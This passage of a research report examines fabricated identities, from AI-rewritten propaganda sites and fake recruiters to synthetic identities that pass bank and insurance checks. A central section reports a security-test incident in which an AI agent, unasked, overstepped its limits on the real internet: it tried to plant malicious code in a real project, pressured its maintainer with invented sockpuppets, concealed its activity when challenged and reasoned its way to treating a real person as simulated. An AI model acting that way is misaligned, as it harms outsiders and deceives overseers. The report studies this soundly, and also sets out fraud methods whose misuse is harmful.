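The finding that its range of topics widened is less secure. The researchers used a statistical model that sorts words into 28 topics and estimates what share of each article belongs to each topic. They then calculated the entropy of each article:

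H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₂₈ log p₂₈)

Here p₁ is the share belonging to the first topic, and so on. The score is zero for an article about one topic and high for one that mixes many topics evenly. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. But because the score measures how mixed each article is, a site that published one article on each of 28 topics would score zero. The wider choice of sources is better evidence of greater range.

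A separate test scored articles from 0 to 1 for whether they covered a subject. Between June and October 2023, the average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns and from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime, while the score for US domestic news fell. The increases remained after the researchers allowed for coverage of Ukraine and Israel.

Wack and colleagues tested persuasion by showing 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten published after it. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with an article's main point. The older articles did slightly better, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. The older articles were stolen from working partisan outlets, so the model's rewrites were about as persuasive as real published articles, at least on this subject.

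The switch also made copied stories harder to trace, which may matter more to a checker than the extra output. Before the switch, she could find the original of a DC Weekly story by searching for one of its sentences, but afterwards such searches returned nothing. The researchers could still match many stories to their sources by comparing facts, quotations, dates and pictures, but that takes much longer. The Burke Institute, by contrast, left its stolen articles in a recognisable form, and OpenAI traced nearly all of those it examined.

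### From one site to about 300

The BBC exposed DC Weekly in December 2023, and its operators soon had several similar sites. Recorded Future, a security company, calls the wider network CopyCop or Storm-1516 and attributes it to John Mark Dougan, a former Florida sheriff's deputy who lives in Moscow. Other researchers use the name Storm-1516 only for one of the influence operations whose stories the sites publish.

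Recorded Future reported in *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* that the CopyCop network registered 120 websites in three days in May 2024. The company also counted more than 1,000 author profiles. In its latest count, from September 2025, it found about 300 new sites that year, 94 of them aimed at Germany's election.

Many of these sites do little at first. The operators registered 35 American-themed sites on one day in January 2025. By the time of the September report, only six had carried the network's own planted stories or attracted any mention on social media. The other 29 published only rewritten news, which gave them an archive and a longer history by the time the operators needed them.

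The network also invented a fact-checking organisation, Truefact, with pages in several languages including Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. Its French page carried a fabricated investigation of Moldova's president. A reader looking for a fact-check could therefore find one published by the same network that spread the false claim.

Recorded Future thinks the operators run modified versions of Meta's freely available Llama 3 models on their own servers. No AI company can close their accounts the way OpenAI closed those of the Burke Institute's promoters. But the modified models follow instructions less reliably. One supposed exclusive about a planned Russian attack ended with the model's own note describing its "rewrite".

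The false websites had funding before the switch to AI. Hock (2026), in *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“*, reports that data stolen from Dougan's devices show funding from a Moscow think tank. In 2022 and 2023, an associate who, according to earlier press reports, belongs to Russian military intelligence regularly sent him proof of payments for running the sites. Dougan denies any links to the Russian government, according to Huet, Wolf and Maitland (2026), in *Russian Influence Campaign Shifts to Target Ukraine's European Allies Funding its Defense*.

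Huet and colleagues also report that Storm-1516 mostly used invented local outlets until mid-2025, but since July of that year has repeatedly copied the names and logos of real ones. It has also put false stories under the names of nine French journalists. The headline of NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* gives a figure of 850 per cent for the tactic's growth in a year. The operators may have found that readers ignore an outlet they have never heard of, even if it has a full archive of machine-written news. If such sites had been convincing enough, the operators would have had less reason to risk a denial from a real newspaper.

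An invented outlet is also easier to overlook when there are many others like it. *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reports that one investigator has identified more than 15,000 AI-generated news sites in French alone. Recorded Future found 141 new CopyCop sites posing as French outlets, less than 1 per cent of that number.

### Companies whose staff do not exist

Job applicants have to check employers too, and North Korean hackers have exploited this. *Contagious Interview* (2025), by the security company Silent Push, describes three cryptocurrency front companies, BlockNovas, Angeloper Agency and SoftGlide, that offered fake job interviews to infect applicants' computers. Silent Push found that the hackers had used AI to generate employee profiles.

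An applicant who looked up a recruiter from a fake company could find a company website and staff profiles that supported each other, but the same people had made all of them. Profiles of colleagues also make a company look bigger.

If the people behind a front company have registered it, a business register can correctly show that the company exists, but that would not show an applicant whether it employs anybody. Applicants may also be reluctant to ask more questions, since they want the job and don't want to seem rude.

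A later scam of the same kind went further by putting people on video calls, so an applicant who insisted on meeting someone face to face on screen could have done so. A reporter for Indicator joined a call with two men who were supposedly hiring, one of whom said he was based in Miami. They set a live coding exercise, and the code secretly stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets from candidates' computers. Google's threat researchers and two other security experts supported the conclusion that North Korea was behind the scam.

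### Buying a site with a past

An operator can get a site with a history by buying an established publication. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) describes Brown Brothers Media, which bought sites known for subjects such as space travel, parenting and business news, then filled them with thousands of AI-generated articles a month. The reporters also found fake writers and plagiarism. In 2025 the company said its sites had passed 50 million page views a month, a figure that outsiders can't easily verify. When the reporters began asking questions, the company deleted large amounts of material.

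The company wanted readers, and there is no suggestion that it was helping anyone pass an identity check. But buying an existing site avoids much of the difficulty with borrowed names, because the former publisher gave up control willingly and has less reason to complain than a newspaper whose logo appears on a false site. The old articles and any links from other publications are real, but the newer articles may be credited to writers who do not exist. Caulfield's advice to trust stories on a recognisable domain depends on the people who earned its reputation still running it.

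Columbia Journalism Review's *When the Pink-Slime Researchers Become the Pink Slime* (2025) found a similar change at the website of the Indian Defence Review, once a peer-reviewed journal on military affairs. The site was publishing articles about Atlantis and window cleaning, and it attributed invented remarks to Emily Bell, who directs a journalism research centre at Columbia University.

It is cheaper to take over only an abandoned web address, as the AutoBait network did. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) found two such addresses among sites that spread Storm-1516's stories. One had belonged to an Armenian news company until 2019 and the other to a travel agency. Both were re-registered in late 2025 and began publishing political news. An older address may rank higher in search results.

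Someone who can't buy a history may make one up. Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher quoted in Citizen Lab's *Inside the Fake Copyright Racket Silencing News Outlets* (2026), says it is "almost trivial" to set up websites and backdate them. He was describing people who make false copyright complaints against journalists, but a date on a page is equally weak evidence of a long career.

### What a second search would find

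The table gives a rough judgement of what a checker who has found one of these organisations could learn in another ten minutes, if she chose the right question.

| What she found first | A useful second check | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Burke Institute article | Search for a sentence from it, or write to the named expert | Exposed quickly |
| Doctor in an advertisement | Look for the doctor on a medical register | Exposed, unless a real doctor has the same name |
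| Rewritten story on a false news site | Look for the journalist's work elsewhere | Suspicious, but seldom conclusive |
| Story under a copied newspaper brand | Go to the newspaper's usual address | Exposed quickly |
| Company with invented staff | Contact a past employee or client she found independently | Often inconclusive |
| Writer on a purchased news site | Find out who owns the site now | May survive |

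The Burke Institute would have been the easiest to expose. It listed at least three current and former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, but Brandt reports that none of them had heard of it. UNICEF denied being a partner, though the institute's website continued to claim it was. One email to UNICEF or any of those three experts would have revealed a false claim. Yet OpenAI believed it was the first to report the operation, 18 months after the site was registered, so either few people had checked or those who did had not reported what they found.

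More searching might not have helped, because the operators also tried to influence what further searches would find. Meta, which removed related accounts from Facebook and Instagram, said the operators had tried to place fabricated papers by fictitious authors on genuine academic hosting sites. Someone who searched for one of those authors might have found a paper on a reputable site and stopped checking.

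Doctors are easier to check than freelance writers because a practising doctor should appear on an official register, so a missing entry suggests that the claim to practise is false. The test is weaker for common names. A real Andrew Hart may well practise somewhere, and the checker would then have to ask him whether he had recommended the app.

Most countries have no such register for journalists. DFRLab examined 18 Armenian-language news sites linked to Storm-1516 and found three bylines that appeared on two of them. The researchers could find no real journalists with those names, though a casual reader might assume that someone who writes for two outlets is an established reporter. The researchers also had much other evidence that the sites were connected, which someone with only a name to check would not have.

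Some false stories draw support from real outlets instead of fake ones. More than half of the stories in DFRLab's study first appeared in established Turkish media, which have real audiences and different political leanings. Accounts linked to Storm-1516 then cited "Turkish media reports". DFRLab found no technical sign that one operator ran those outlets and did not establish that they were knowingly involved. A second search would confirm that the outlets were real and separately owned, but the checker would still need to ask where each outlet got the story.

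A purchased site creates a similar problem for someone checking on a person. Suppose an editor looks up a writer, finds her work in a publication that has existed for 15 years, and calls the publication to ask about her. If the site has been sold, the call goes to the new owner, who can confirm that she writes for them.

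## Can an AI agent build the trail by itself?

People planned every false trail described so far, and they usually also ran the accounts, sent the pitches and answered the questions. An agent working alone would have to do all of that. It would have to make the parts of the trail, such as accounts and biographies, and keep the invented person consistent for as long as anybody might check. If nobody had asked it to invent a person, it would also have to come up with the idea.

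An agent may be good at one of these tasks and poor at another. Its ability to make the parts is least in doubt, because language models already write biographies, articles and simple websites for very little money. The evidence on whether agents can keep the parts consistent is patchier, and most of what we know about agents inventing people unasked comes from a single incident in July 2026.

### Invented people in a security test

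The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had set agents a cybersecurity challenge that required them to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, staff ran the challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took one or more unauthorised actions on the real internet, aimed at real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two, in a single run, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

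Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 acted without authorisation in nine of its 43 runs at the challenge, or about one in five. It probably invented people in fewer runs, because most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent.

That agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It researched the project's maintainers, submitted a change containing the malicious code, and created several fake identities to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused the change.

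The fake identities were sockpuppets, and the agent had them support one another, much as Douceur's attacker would. Their identity trails were thin. All the unauthorised activity took place between 25 and 28 July, so any account the agent opened was at most a few days old, and a maintainer who checked when it was opened would have had a warning.

The maintainer could also judge the code without knowing who had sent it. An editor can't judge an opinion column that way, nor can a bank judge a new customer. The maintainer's refusal is therefore good evidence that human review can catch malicious code, but weak evidence about whether the invented people would have passed an identity check. UK AISI warned that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on somebody being alert.

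### How far was it unasked?

The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the agent had created the personas and attacked the project "all without human instruction". Nobody had told the agent to invent people or deceive anyone, but the institute had told it to retrieve the data, and it invented people to do that. An agent without a difficult task would have had less reason to invent them.

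The conditions of the test also made such behaviour more likely. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't been clear that models trained to behave acceptably needed that instruction.

In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge by permitted means, which gave it more reason to look for others. But the mistake can't be the whole explanation, because the institute saw the same behaviour in some runs where the agent had all the instructions it needed.

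The incident shows that an agent can invent people on its own initiative. It provides little evidence of how often agents do so in ordinary use, where the filters are normally on. The institute had seen no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

### A real person taken for a fake one

In its notes, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as though the designers of the exercise had made them up, but the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Like an editor looking up an unknown writer, the agent had to judge whether someone was real, and it judged wrongly.

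Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), from the same institute, examined how this happened in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They asked Mythos 5 and other models whether the maintainer was real, and listed 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid.

Mythos 5 most often cited a file called CLAUDE.md in the maintainer's project as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent planted for the exercise, although programmers use such files to give instructions to an AI coding assistant. It also noted that the maintainer's biography mentioned AI tools and invited contributions, that the maintainer had approved some of their own changes within about a minute, and that few people had downloaded the software.

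A real hobby programmer who uses AI tools could easily leave all of these traces, so their likelihood ratios were close to 1. The model still treated them as strong evidence. In about 1 per cent of responses, it even inferred a carefully made simulation because independent sources agreed too well about the date. The researchers replied that a lack of inconsistencies counts against a simulation.

All the invalid arguments supported the view that the maintainer was fake. Mythos 5 used more of them than less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of "motivated reasoning", in which the model favours conclusions that would make it acceptable to continue the task. They suspect that training rewarded such reasoning when it helped a model finish its work, but they had little information about the training and describe their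 evidence as indirect.

This should worry anyone who wants an agent to check identities, because many honest beginners have short histories and few contacts, and use their biographies to seek work. People examining Maisy Kinsley's contacts made a similar mistake about a real dog photographer. A phone call corrected them, but Mythos 5 was much harder to correct.

To test this, the researchers replayed the incident without internet access, using another program to imitate the responses of websites and tools. When an agent's record of a long task grows too large, the agent replaces it with a summary. The researchers edited that summary and added as many as 16 details that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then let the model continue, and separately asked it about the maintainer.

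With about four added details, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the scope of the task. But even with all 16 details, it carried on in every run. When the researchers also added a section with instructions not to attack, it still carried on in three of 25 runs. These counts include runs in which the model only prepared an attack.

Most of the other models in this experiment also attacked in some situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person. This mismatch between answers and behaviour depended partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers just asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear mismatch. Even so, an operator who asks an agent whether it would deceive a stranger can't rely on the answer.

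### Do newer models still do it?

The researchers then built 100 simulated security challenges to test whether the incident was a fluke. Each began with a summary of failed attempts and included opportunities for the model to attack an outsider. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it didn't, the main reason that appeared in its reasoning.

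| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
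| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

These percentages measure attempted attacks, which don't always require an invented person. Opus 4.8 tried to deliver malicious code in only 8 per cent of its runs but created a fake identity in 27 per cent. It went on to influence a human reviewer in just 6 per cent. That could mean that inventing people is easier than making use of them. However, about three-quarters of Opus 4.8's runs ended early because the model reached the limit on how much text it could handle, so it may have stopped before it could use some of the identities.

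How reassuring a low score is depends on why the agent stopped. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but it mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might behave differently if those obstacles were lower. In one run, Mythos 5 abandoned its plan after failing to get an email address or an account on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. A person can get past a sign-up check for a few cents, as the verification prices showed, but an agent with no money or phone may find the same check much harder.

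Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often, but they were also more likely to raise the possibility that they were being tested. Mythos 5 did so in only 2 per cent of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit better training.

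GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret for a different reason. In 89 per cent of its runs, its output correctly stated that the responses it received were fabricated. It may therefore have acted more freely than it would have on the real internet, although the attacks were outside its instructions.

### Agents told to run fake accounts

In *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported for the New York Times that Iran, China and groups in Israel had used hundreds of agents to open networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and fill them with false political posts. US officials said it was one of the first times that agents based on Chinese models had handled every stage of an influence campaign, from creating the accounts to coordinating what they posted. In most cases, the operators had turned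 off the safeguards that would normally make a model refuse.

A longer version of the article, reprinted as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), describes some of the campaigns. The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans in major cities and tagged journalists and politicians in their comments. They were active in the first half of 2026 and had nearly 80,000 followers. Investigators concluded that the Iranian and Chinese governments had backed their countries' campaigns, and traced two Israeli campaigns to private companies. In one of the Israeli campaigns, agents created thousands of accounts that posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu in discussions of Israel's coming election.

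This is the best evidence that agents can create and run personas in bulk, but the officials spoke anonymously, and outsiders can't check how much the agents did without help. Meta's August report gives some on-the-record support. The company said that AI was now part of automated systems that could produce, adapt and distribute content "with minimal human intervention", and it identified Iranian and Israeli campaigns that used AI, though it gave no details.

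The Iranian network's 80,000 followers are less impressive than they sound. If the network had 400 accounts, a number chosen only for illustration, that would be an average of 200 followers per account. Some of the followers may also have been fake, since followers are cheap to buy.

People who knew about the campaigns called them crude. The personas also needed much less of a trail than an invented journalist or job applicant, because few people would expect an ordinary American who comments on politics to appear in news articles or on a former employer's staff page. So the campaigns are good evidence that agents can open accounts and post from them, but weak evidence that agents can fabricate a career that several sources appear to confirm.

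Renée DiResta, who studies online influence campaigns, argues in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) that AI can increase the number and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it is still unclear whether they change public opinion. She opens with Iranian state propagandists who used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns. People were in charge of those campaigns, and the model did desk work, much as ChatGPT did for the operators behind Ervin Hoskins.

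Her doubt is less reassuring to someone checking a stranger's identity, because an invented job applicant has to convince only one employer, while a campaign may need to sway thousands of people to have an effect.

### Keeping a persona consistent

A persona that only posts comments needs little memory, but one that corresponds with an editor has to remember what it told her and keep its answers consistent with whatever she finds elsewhere. Thomas Ryan could change Robin Sage's biography when somebody questioned it, but an editor who had kept the old version might have noticed the change.

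On long tasks, an agent relies on summaries of its earlier work, which leave things out and may introduce mistakes. In the security incident, the summaries described real people as "personas" and parts of the real internet as simulated, and the agent started with those errors whenever it continued from one of these summaries. It could lose or garble a detail about an invented person in the same way. A checker might learn more by asking about something the person mentioned in passing three weeks earlier than by asking about a degree listed on the résumé.

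In the simulated challenges, models also often described the websites they were using as real in one part of a run and simulated in another. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every step, its answers became more likely to describe the maintainer as simulated as the task went on, even though its summary contained all 16 details to the contrary. These were judgements about the outside world, and an agent might do better at remembering facts about a character it was playing.

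The agents in the original incident also left accounts for one another. One posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used those accounts. An account can therefore outlast the agent that opened it, but the next agent to use it knows only as much about the persona's past as it can find in writing.

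Agents appear to do better at conversation. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel and colleagues studied romance-baiting, in which scammers spend weeks building a relationship before asking for money. Participants in their experiment didn't know whether a person or a model was writing to them. After a week, they trusted the model more than the human operators, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.007). They also complied with 46 per cent of the model's requests, compared with 18 per cent of the humans'.

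Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people from inside scam operations, and concluded that 87 per cent of the labour was routine conversation that a model could take over. These results are strong evidence that a model can keep up a sympathetic character for a week of text messages. The 37 imaginary victims kept some conversations going for longer, but with a more gullible audience. Gaining someone's trust in conversation is also different from passing an identity check, because someone who likes a new acquaintance may never look for that person's former employer.

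In *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (2025), Mooney and colleagues tested whether an agent behaves like the person it has described. They first drew out each agent's views and attitudes, then had it take part in a conversation and checked whether it behaved as those views would predict. They found significant inconsistencies across model families and sizes, even where individual answers resembled a human's.

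The two studies are compatible. A person chatting with a model judges whether each reply is warm and sensible, and is unlikely to compare it with a questionnaire the model completed earlier, as Mooney and colleagues did. Few editors or recruiters would make that comparison, and real people don't always act on their stated views either, so this kind of inconsistency is a poor sign of a fake. A contradiction about where someone worked would be a better one. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more consistent.

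Small error rates matter more over time. Suppose an agent makes a noticeable slip in a fraction *s* of its messages, and that slips occur independently. The chance that it gets through *n* messages without one is:

(1 − s)ⁿ

If one message in a hundred contains a slip, the agent has a 90 per cent chance of getting through ten messages without one, but only a 37 per cent chance of getting through a hundred. If it slips once in a thousand messages, its chance of getting through a hundred rises to 90 per cent. Nobody has measured this rate for an agent maintaining a full identity trail. A slip helps a checker only if they see both conflicting statements, and someone who exchanges three emails with a writer before publishing her work may never see both.

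### What nobody has shown yet

No published case shows an agent maintaining a complete fabricated identity trail for months and then passing a check by someone determined to expose it. The closest cases each lack something important.

| Case | Who wanted the invented people | Duration | Scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5's fake identities | Nobody asked for them | Four days at most | A maintainer rejected the code |
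| Iranian accounts | The campaign's operators | Up to six months | Platforms and US intelligence detected the campaign |
| Romance-baiting study | Researchers | One week | Participants judged the conversation |
| 37 imaginary victims | Researchers | Up to 28 days | Scammers who hoped to profit |

The Iranian accounts lasted longest, but they had few biographical details to keep consistent. None of the four cases involved placing articles in real publications under an invented name, and none of the invented people had to pass a bank's identity check.

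The lack of a successful case is only weak evidence that agents can't do this. Most publicly known incidents are ones that somebody detected, so a persona that passed every check would probably not be among them. A controlled trial could give a better answer. Researchers could mix agent-run personas with real volunteers, keep both groups going for six months, and ask consenting editors or recruiters to tell them apart. They would also need to record every time a person helped an agent.

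Even a little help from a person could decide whether the agent succeeds. The agent that gave up because it had no email address or GitHub account might have continued if a person had supplied them. The easiest way to pass as an invented writer is therefore probably to have an agent do most of the writing and a person step in when a website or an editor asks for something the agent can't provide.

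## Do the checks of banks and employers stop people who do not exist?

Banks often ask applicants for things an AI agent would struggle to supply, such as a passport or a face on a live video call. Laws against money laundering require banks to identify new customers, which they do through a know-your-customer (KYC) check. A complete check establishes that the identity exists, that the evidence for it is genuine, and that the identity belongs to the applicant.

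A bank that establishes only part of this can still admit an impostor. A passport office can confirm that a passport is valid without knowing who is holding it. A face match shows that the applicant looks like the photograph on a document, but if the document is a forgery, the photograph may be the forger's own. Different kinds of fraud go wrong at different points:

| Who applies | Does the identity exist? | Is the evidence genuine? | Is the applicant its owner? |
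|---|---|---|---|
| A wholly invented person | No | No | It has no owner |
| A synthetic identity | In part | Some of it | No |
| Someone using a stolen identity | Yes | Often | No |
| A real person acting for somebody else | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Even a perfect identity check would admit the real person acting for somebody else, because he has told the truth about who he is.

Banks give little weight to much of the evidence that persuades an editor. The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud Definition* (2021) treats email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses as details that can support an identity but "cannot establish an identity by themselves". The same presumably applies to articles and social media profiles, so the $516 persona priced earlier would not get a bank account just by having a website.

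### How a rejected application creates a record

A synthetic identity is a false customer built from real and invented personal data. The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) gives the example of "Sam", a 30-year-old copywriter with a wife and two children. His name and date of birth are invented, and the photographs on his social media accounts show other people. His Social Security number, which American lenders use as a general identifier, belongs to a five-year-old.

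In ordinary identity theft, the impostor uses a real person's credit, so the victim tends to notice and complain. Sam does not exist, so nobody complains on his behalf, and the child whose number the fraudster used will not apply for a loan for many years. Fraudsters also use the numbers of elderly and homeless people, who seldom check their credit records.

When Sam applies for credit, the lender requests his history from a credit bureau, a company that keeps records of people's borrowing. The bureau has no record of him, so the lender will typically turn him down. But the enquiry prompts the bureau to open a file in Sam's name, which the next lender to ask will find. The Federal Reserve describes this file as the identity's so-called "proof" of existence.

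The bureau's file only records what Sam told the first lender, so it adds no more than a second copy of his application form would, though to the next lender it looks like corroboration from an independent company. An invented person who has applied once is about as likely to have a file as a real adult, so the likelihood ratio of merely having one is close to 1.

A long record of repaid debts is harder to obtain, because it takes months or years to build and someone has to make the payments. As with an old social media account, this is less of an obstacle to a fraudster who is willing to wait. The payments are real, but they show only that somebody has been repaying the debts, not that Sam exists. Once lenders have raised his limit far enough, the person behind him can borrow the full amount and disappear.

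The bureau also assumes that the first person to apply under a Social Security number is its rightful owner. Anyone who applies later, including the child when she grows up, has to prove who they are.

None of this needs AI. Fraudsters used synthetic identities face to face before computers were common, and in 2013 the US Justice Department charged 18 people over what it called one of the biggest credit card fraud schemes ever. Some of the weakness is peculiar to the United States, which relies heavily on Social Security numbers, even though they rarely change and data breaches often expose them. Until June 2011, a number's first three digits indicated where its holder came from, and a bank could compare them with the application. The government has since assigned numbers at random to protect them, which removed that check. With the holder's consent, a bank can still ask the Social Security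 Administration whether a name, birth date and number match, which should expose Sam.

Losses from synthetic identities are uncertain, and the best-known estimates come from companies with an interest in the subject. Auriemma Group, a consultancy, put American lenders' losses at $6 billion in 2016. ID Analytics, a fraud-detection vendor, estimated that traditional fraud models failed to flag 85 to 95 per cent of potential synthetic identities. ID Analytics had itself identified those applicants as potentially synthetic, so the figure partly measures how often its method and the traditional models gave different results. The Federal Reserve repeats both estimates but warns that experts define and detect this fraud in too many different ways to measure it well.

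### Twenty applicants who did not exist

A direct test avoids that problem, because the tester knows which applicants are false. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, ran one on the federal health insurance Marketplace, where people buy private insurance with a government subsidy. Like a bank, the Marketplace has to verify strangers who apply remotely.

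GAO's investigators invented 20 people. Bagdoyan (2025), in *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act*, told Congress what happened to them:

| Period of cover | Invented applicants | Approved at first | Still covered at the last count |
|---|---|---|---|
| November and December 2024 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2025 | 20, including the same 4 | 19 | 18, in September 2025 |

A check is known to have removed only one of the 20 applicants. The Marketplace cancelled his cover because he had sent no proof of citizenship. In the other failure in 2025, investigators gave up on the application because the insurance broker handling it stopped replying, which may have had nothing to do with suspicion.

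In two of the four applications from 2024, the invented person applied through the Marketplace's website, and its automated identity check correctly rejected them. The process broke down in the procedure for people who fail that check. Investigators sent in fictitious identity documents, and the Marketplace let the applications proceed.

The other two applied through brokers, and nobody asked them for identity documents. The brokers' systems flagged the applicants' Social Security numbers, which the government had never issued, but the Marketplace accepted the applications anyway. In one case, the Marketplace also said it had confirmed the applicant's income from documents the investigators had submitted, although they had submitted none.

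Some of this leniency is deliberate. The Marketplace can grant cover first and ask for documents later, because an honest applicant may need time to find a birth certificate. The four had applied late in the year, so their deadlines for sending documents fell after the cover had ended.

GAO got similar results in tests for 2014 to 2016, well before language models could write an application, so AI can't explain why the invented applicants passed. AI may have made their documents cheaper to produce, but the cost was already small.

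The results of a test this small are easy to overstate. *New Watchdog Report Confirms Significant Structural Failures Enabling Widespread Obamacare Fraud* (2026), a release from the Republican leadership of the House Ways and Means Committee, reports that 100 per cent of fake applicants were approved in late 2024 and 90 per cent were still covered in 2025. The 100 per cent figure is based on four applications. A system that approved 40 per cent of fake applicants would still approve all four about one time in 40. GAO says that its results are illustrative and don't generalise to everyone enrolled.

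The test also can't show how many real enrolments belong to people who don't exist. For that, Bagdoyan compared the Marketplace's records with the government's list of deaths. More than 58,000 of the Social Security numbers used to receive subsidies in 2023, or 0.42 per cent, belonged to people reported dead. For over 19,000 of these, or about 0.14 per cent of all the numbers used, the name and date of birth did not match the list, which could indicate a synthetic identity. This count may include typing errors, and it leaves out any synthetic identity built on a living person's number.

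One number appeared on more than 125 policies, which together provided over 71 years of cover in a single year. The Marketplace does not block a number that is already in use, because the second person to use it may be the rightful owner. Credit bureaus instead trust the first person to use a number. Either approach fails some honest people or admits some false ones, because neither the Marketplace nor the bureaus can tell who owns a number from the number alone.

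Misuse of real people's identities seems to be far more common than the use of invented ones. GAO found that agents or brokers had probably changed somebody's insurance without permission in at least 160,000 applications for 2024, about 1.5 per cent of those it examined. Agents and brokers earn commission on enrolments, while the subsidy goes to the insurer. The House Ways and Means Committee reports that confirmed complaints about unauthorised enrolments and changes rose from 66,548 in 2023 to more than 300,000 in 2025.

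According to *After Booting 760K People From ACA Plans, Trump Administration Has Added Some Back* (Appleby, 2026), the government has since cancelled about 760,000 people's enrolments in an effort against fraud, later reinstated some, and disclosed little about how it chose them. The figure therefore doesn't show how many enrolments were false, let alone how many of the people were invented.

### Pictures of documents

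Banks have evidence that AI-made identities have passed their checks. FinCEN (2024), the US Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports of suspicious activity, issued an alert after banks began reporting suspected AI-generated media more often in 2023 and 2024. Criminals had altered or generated pictures of driving licences and passports, sometimes combining them with stolen or invented personal details. Some had opened accounts this way and used them to launder money from other frauds.

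So documents that banks believe to be AI-made have passed checks at real institutions. It is unclear how often this happens, because the alert doesn't give the number of accounts or attempts, and banks can report only the forgeries they eventually notice. Reports might also have increased partly because bank staff had learned to suspect AI.

According to FinCEN, banks often missed false documents when a customer opened an account and caught them later, frequently by rechecking the original paperwork and in other cases after unusual account activity. Some of the customers' faces came from online galleries of generated portraits, so a generated face can sometimes be as traceable as a stolen one.

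In a 2024 alert, FinCEN recommends live checks by audio or video, but warns that criminals may be able to generate the responses. It expects the generated responses to sometimes contain inconsistencies. Those inconsistencies offer less protection now if generated video has improved since the alert, which includes no test of how well live checks work.

People can also order fake documents online. From about 2021 to 2024, the website OnlyFake sold pictures of fake identity documents, including driving licences from all 50 American states and passports from more than 50 countries. Its Ukrainian operator, Yurii Nazarenko, pleaded guilty in February 2026. Many banks and cryptocurrency exchanges accept a scan or photograph of a document, according to *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty To Selling More Than 10,000*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. A picture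 of a passport could therefore be useful to a customer even though the passport itself did not exist.

OnlyFake produced at least about 10,000 pictures, and Nazarenko agreed to forfeit $1.2 million as the site's proceeds. If that was everything the site earned, the average price was at most $120 per picture. At that price, adding one to the $516 persona would bring the total to about $636. The real average may have been much lower, because OnlyFake offered bulk discounts and sold packages of up to 1,000 pictures.

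The prosecutors say that the 10,000 pictures allowed people to get around KYC checks, but they don't say how many attempts succeeded, so we can't tell how many bank accounts were opened with them. A bank that confirms passport details with the issuing country should reject an invented passport, however good the picture is.

The part AI played is also uncertain. The prosecutors' announcement doesn't mention it, although Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail* describes the site as driven by AI. In June 2026 a judge sentenced Nazarenko to the year he had already spent in jail, out of a possible 15. Losing the proceeds may do more than the jail term to deter others from running such a site, but both deter only people who expect to be caught.

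Cox (2026), in *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin*, reports that North Koreans "came knocking" at OnlyFake. North Korea has a use for false documents because it has placed workers in Western companies under other people's names to earn foreign currency.

### Hired under somebody else's name

One of the best-documented cases happened at KnowBe4, an American company that trains other companies' staff to recognise online deception. In July 2024 it disclosed that it had hired a North Korean as a software engineer. Staff had interviewed him by video four times and compared his face with the photograph on his application, and his background check had found no problems.

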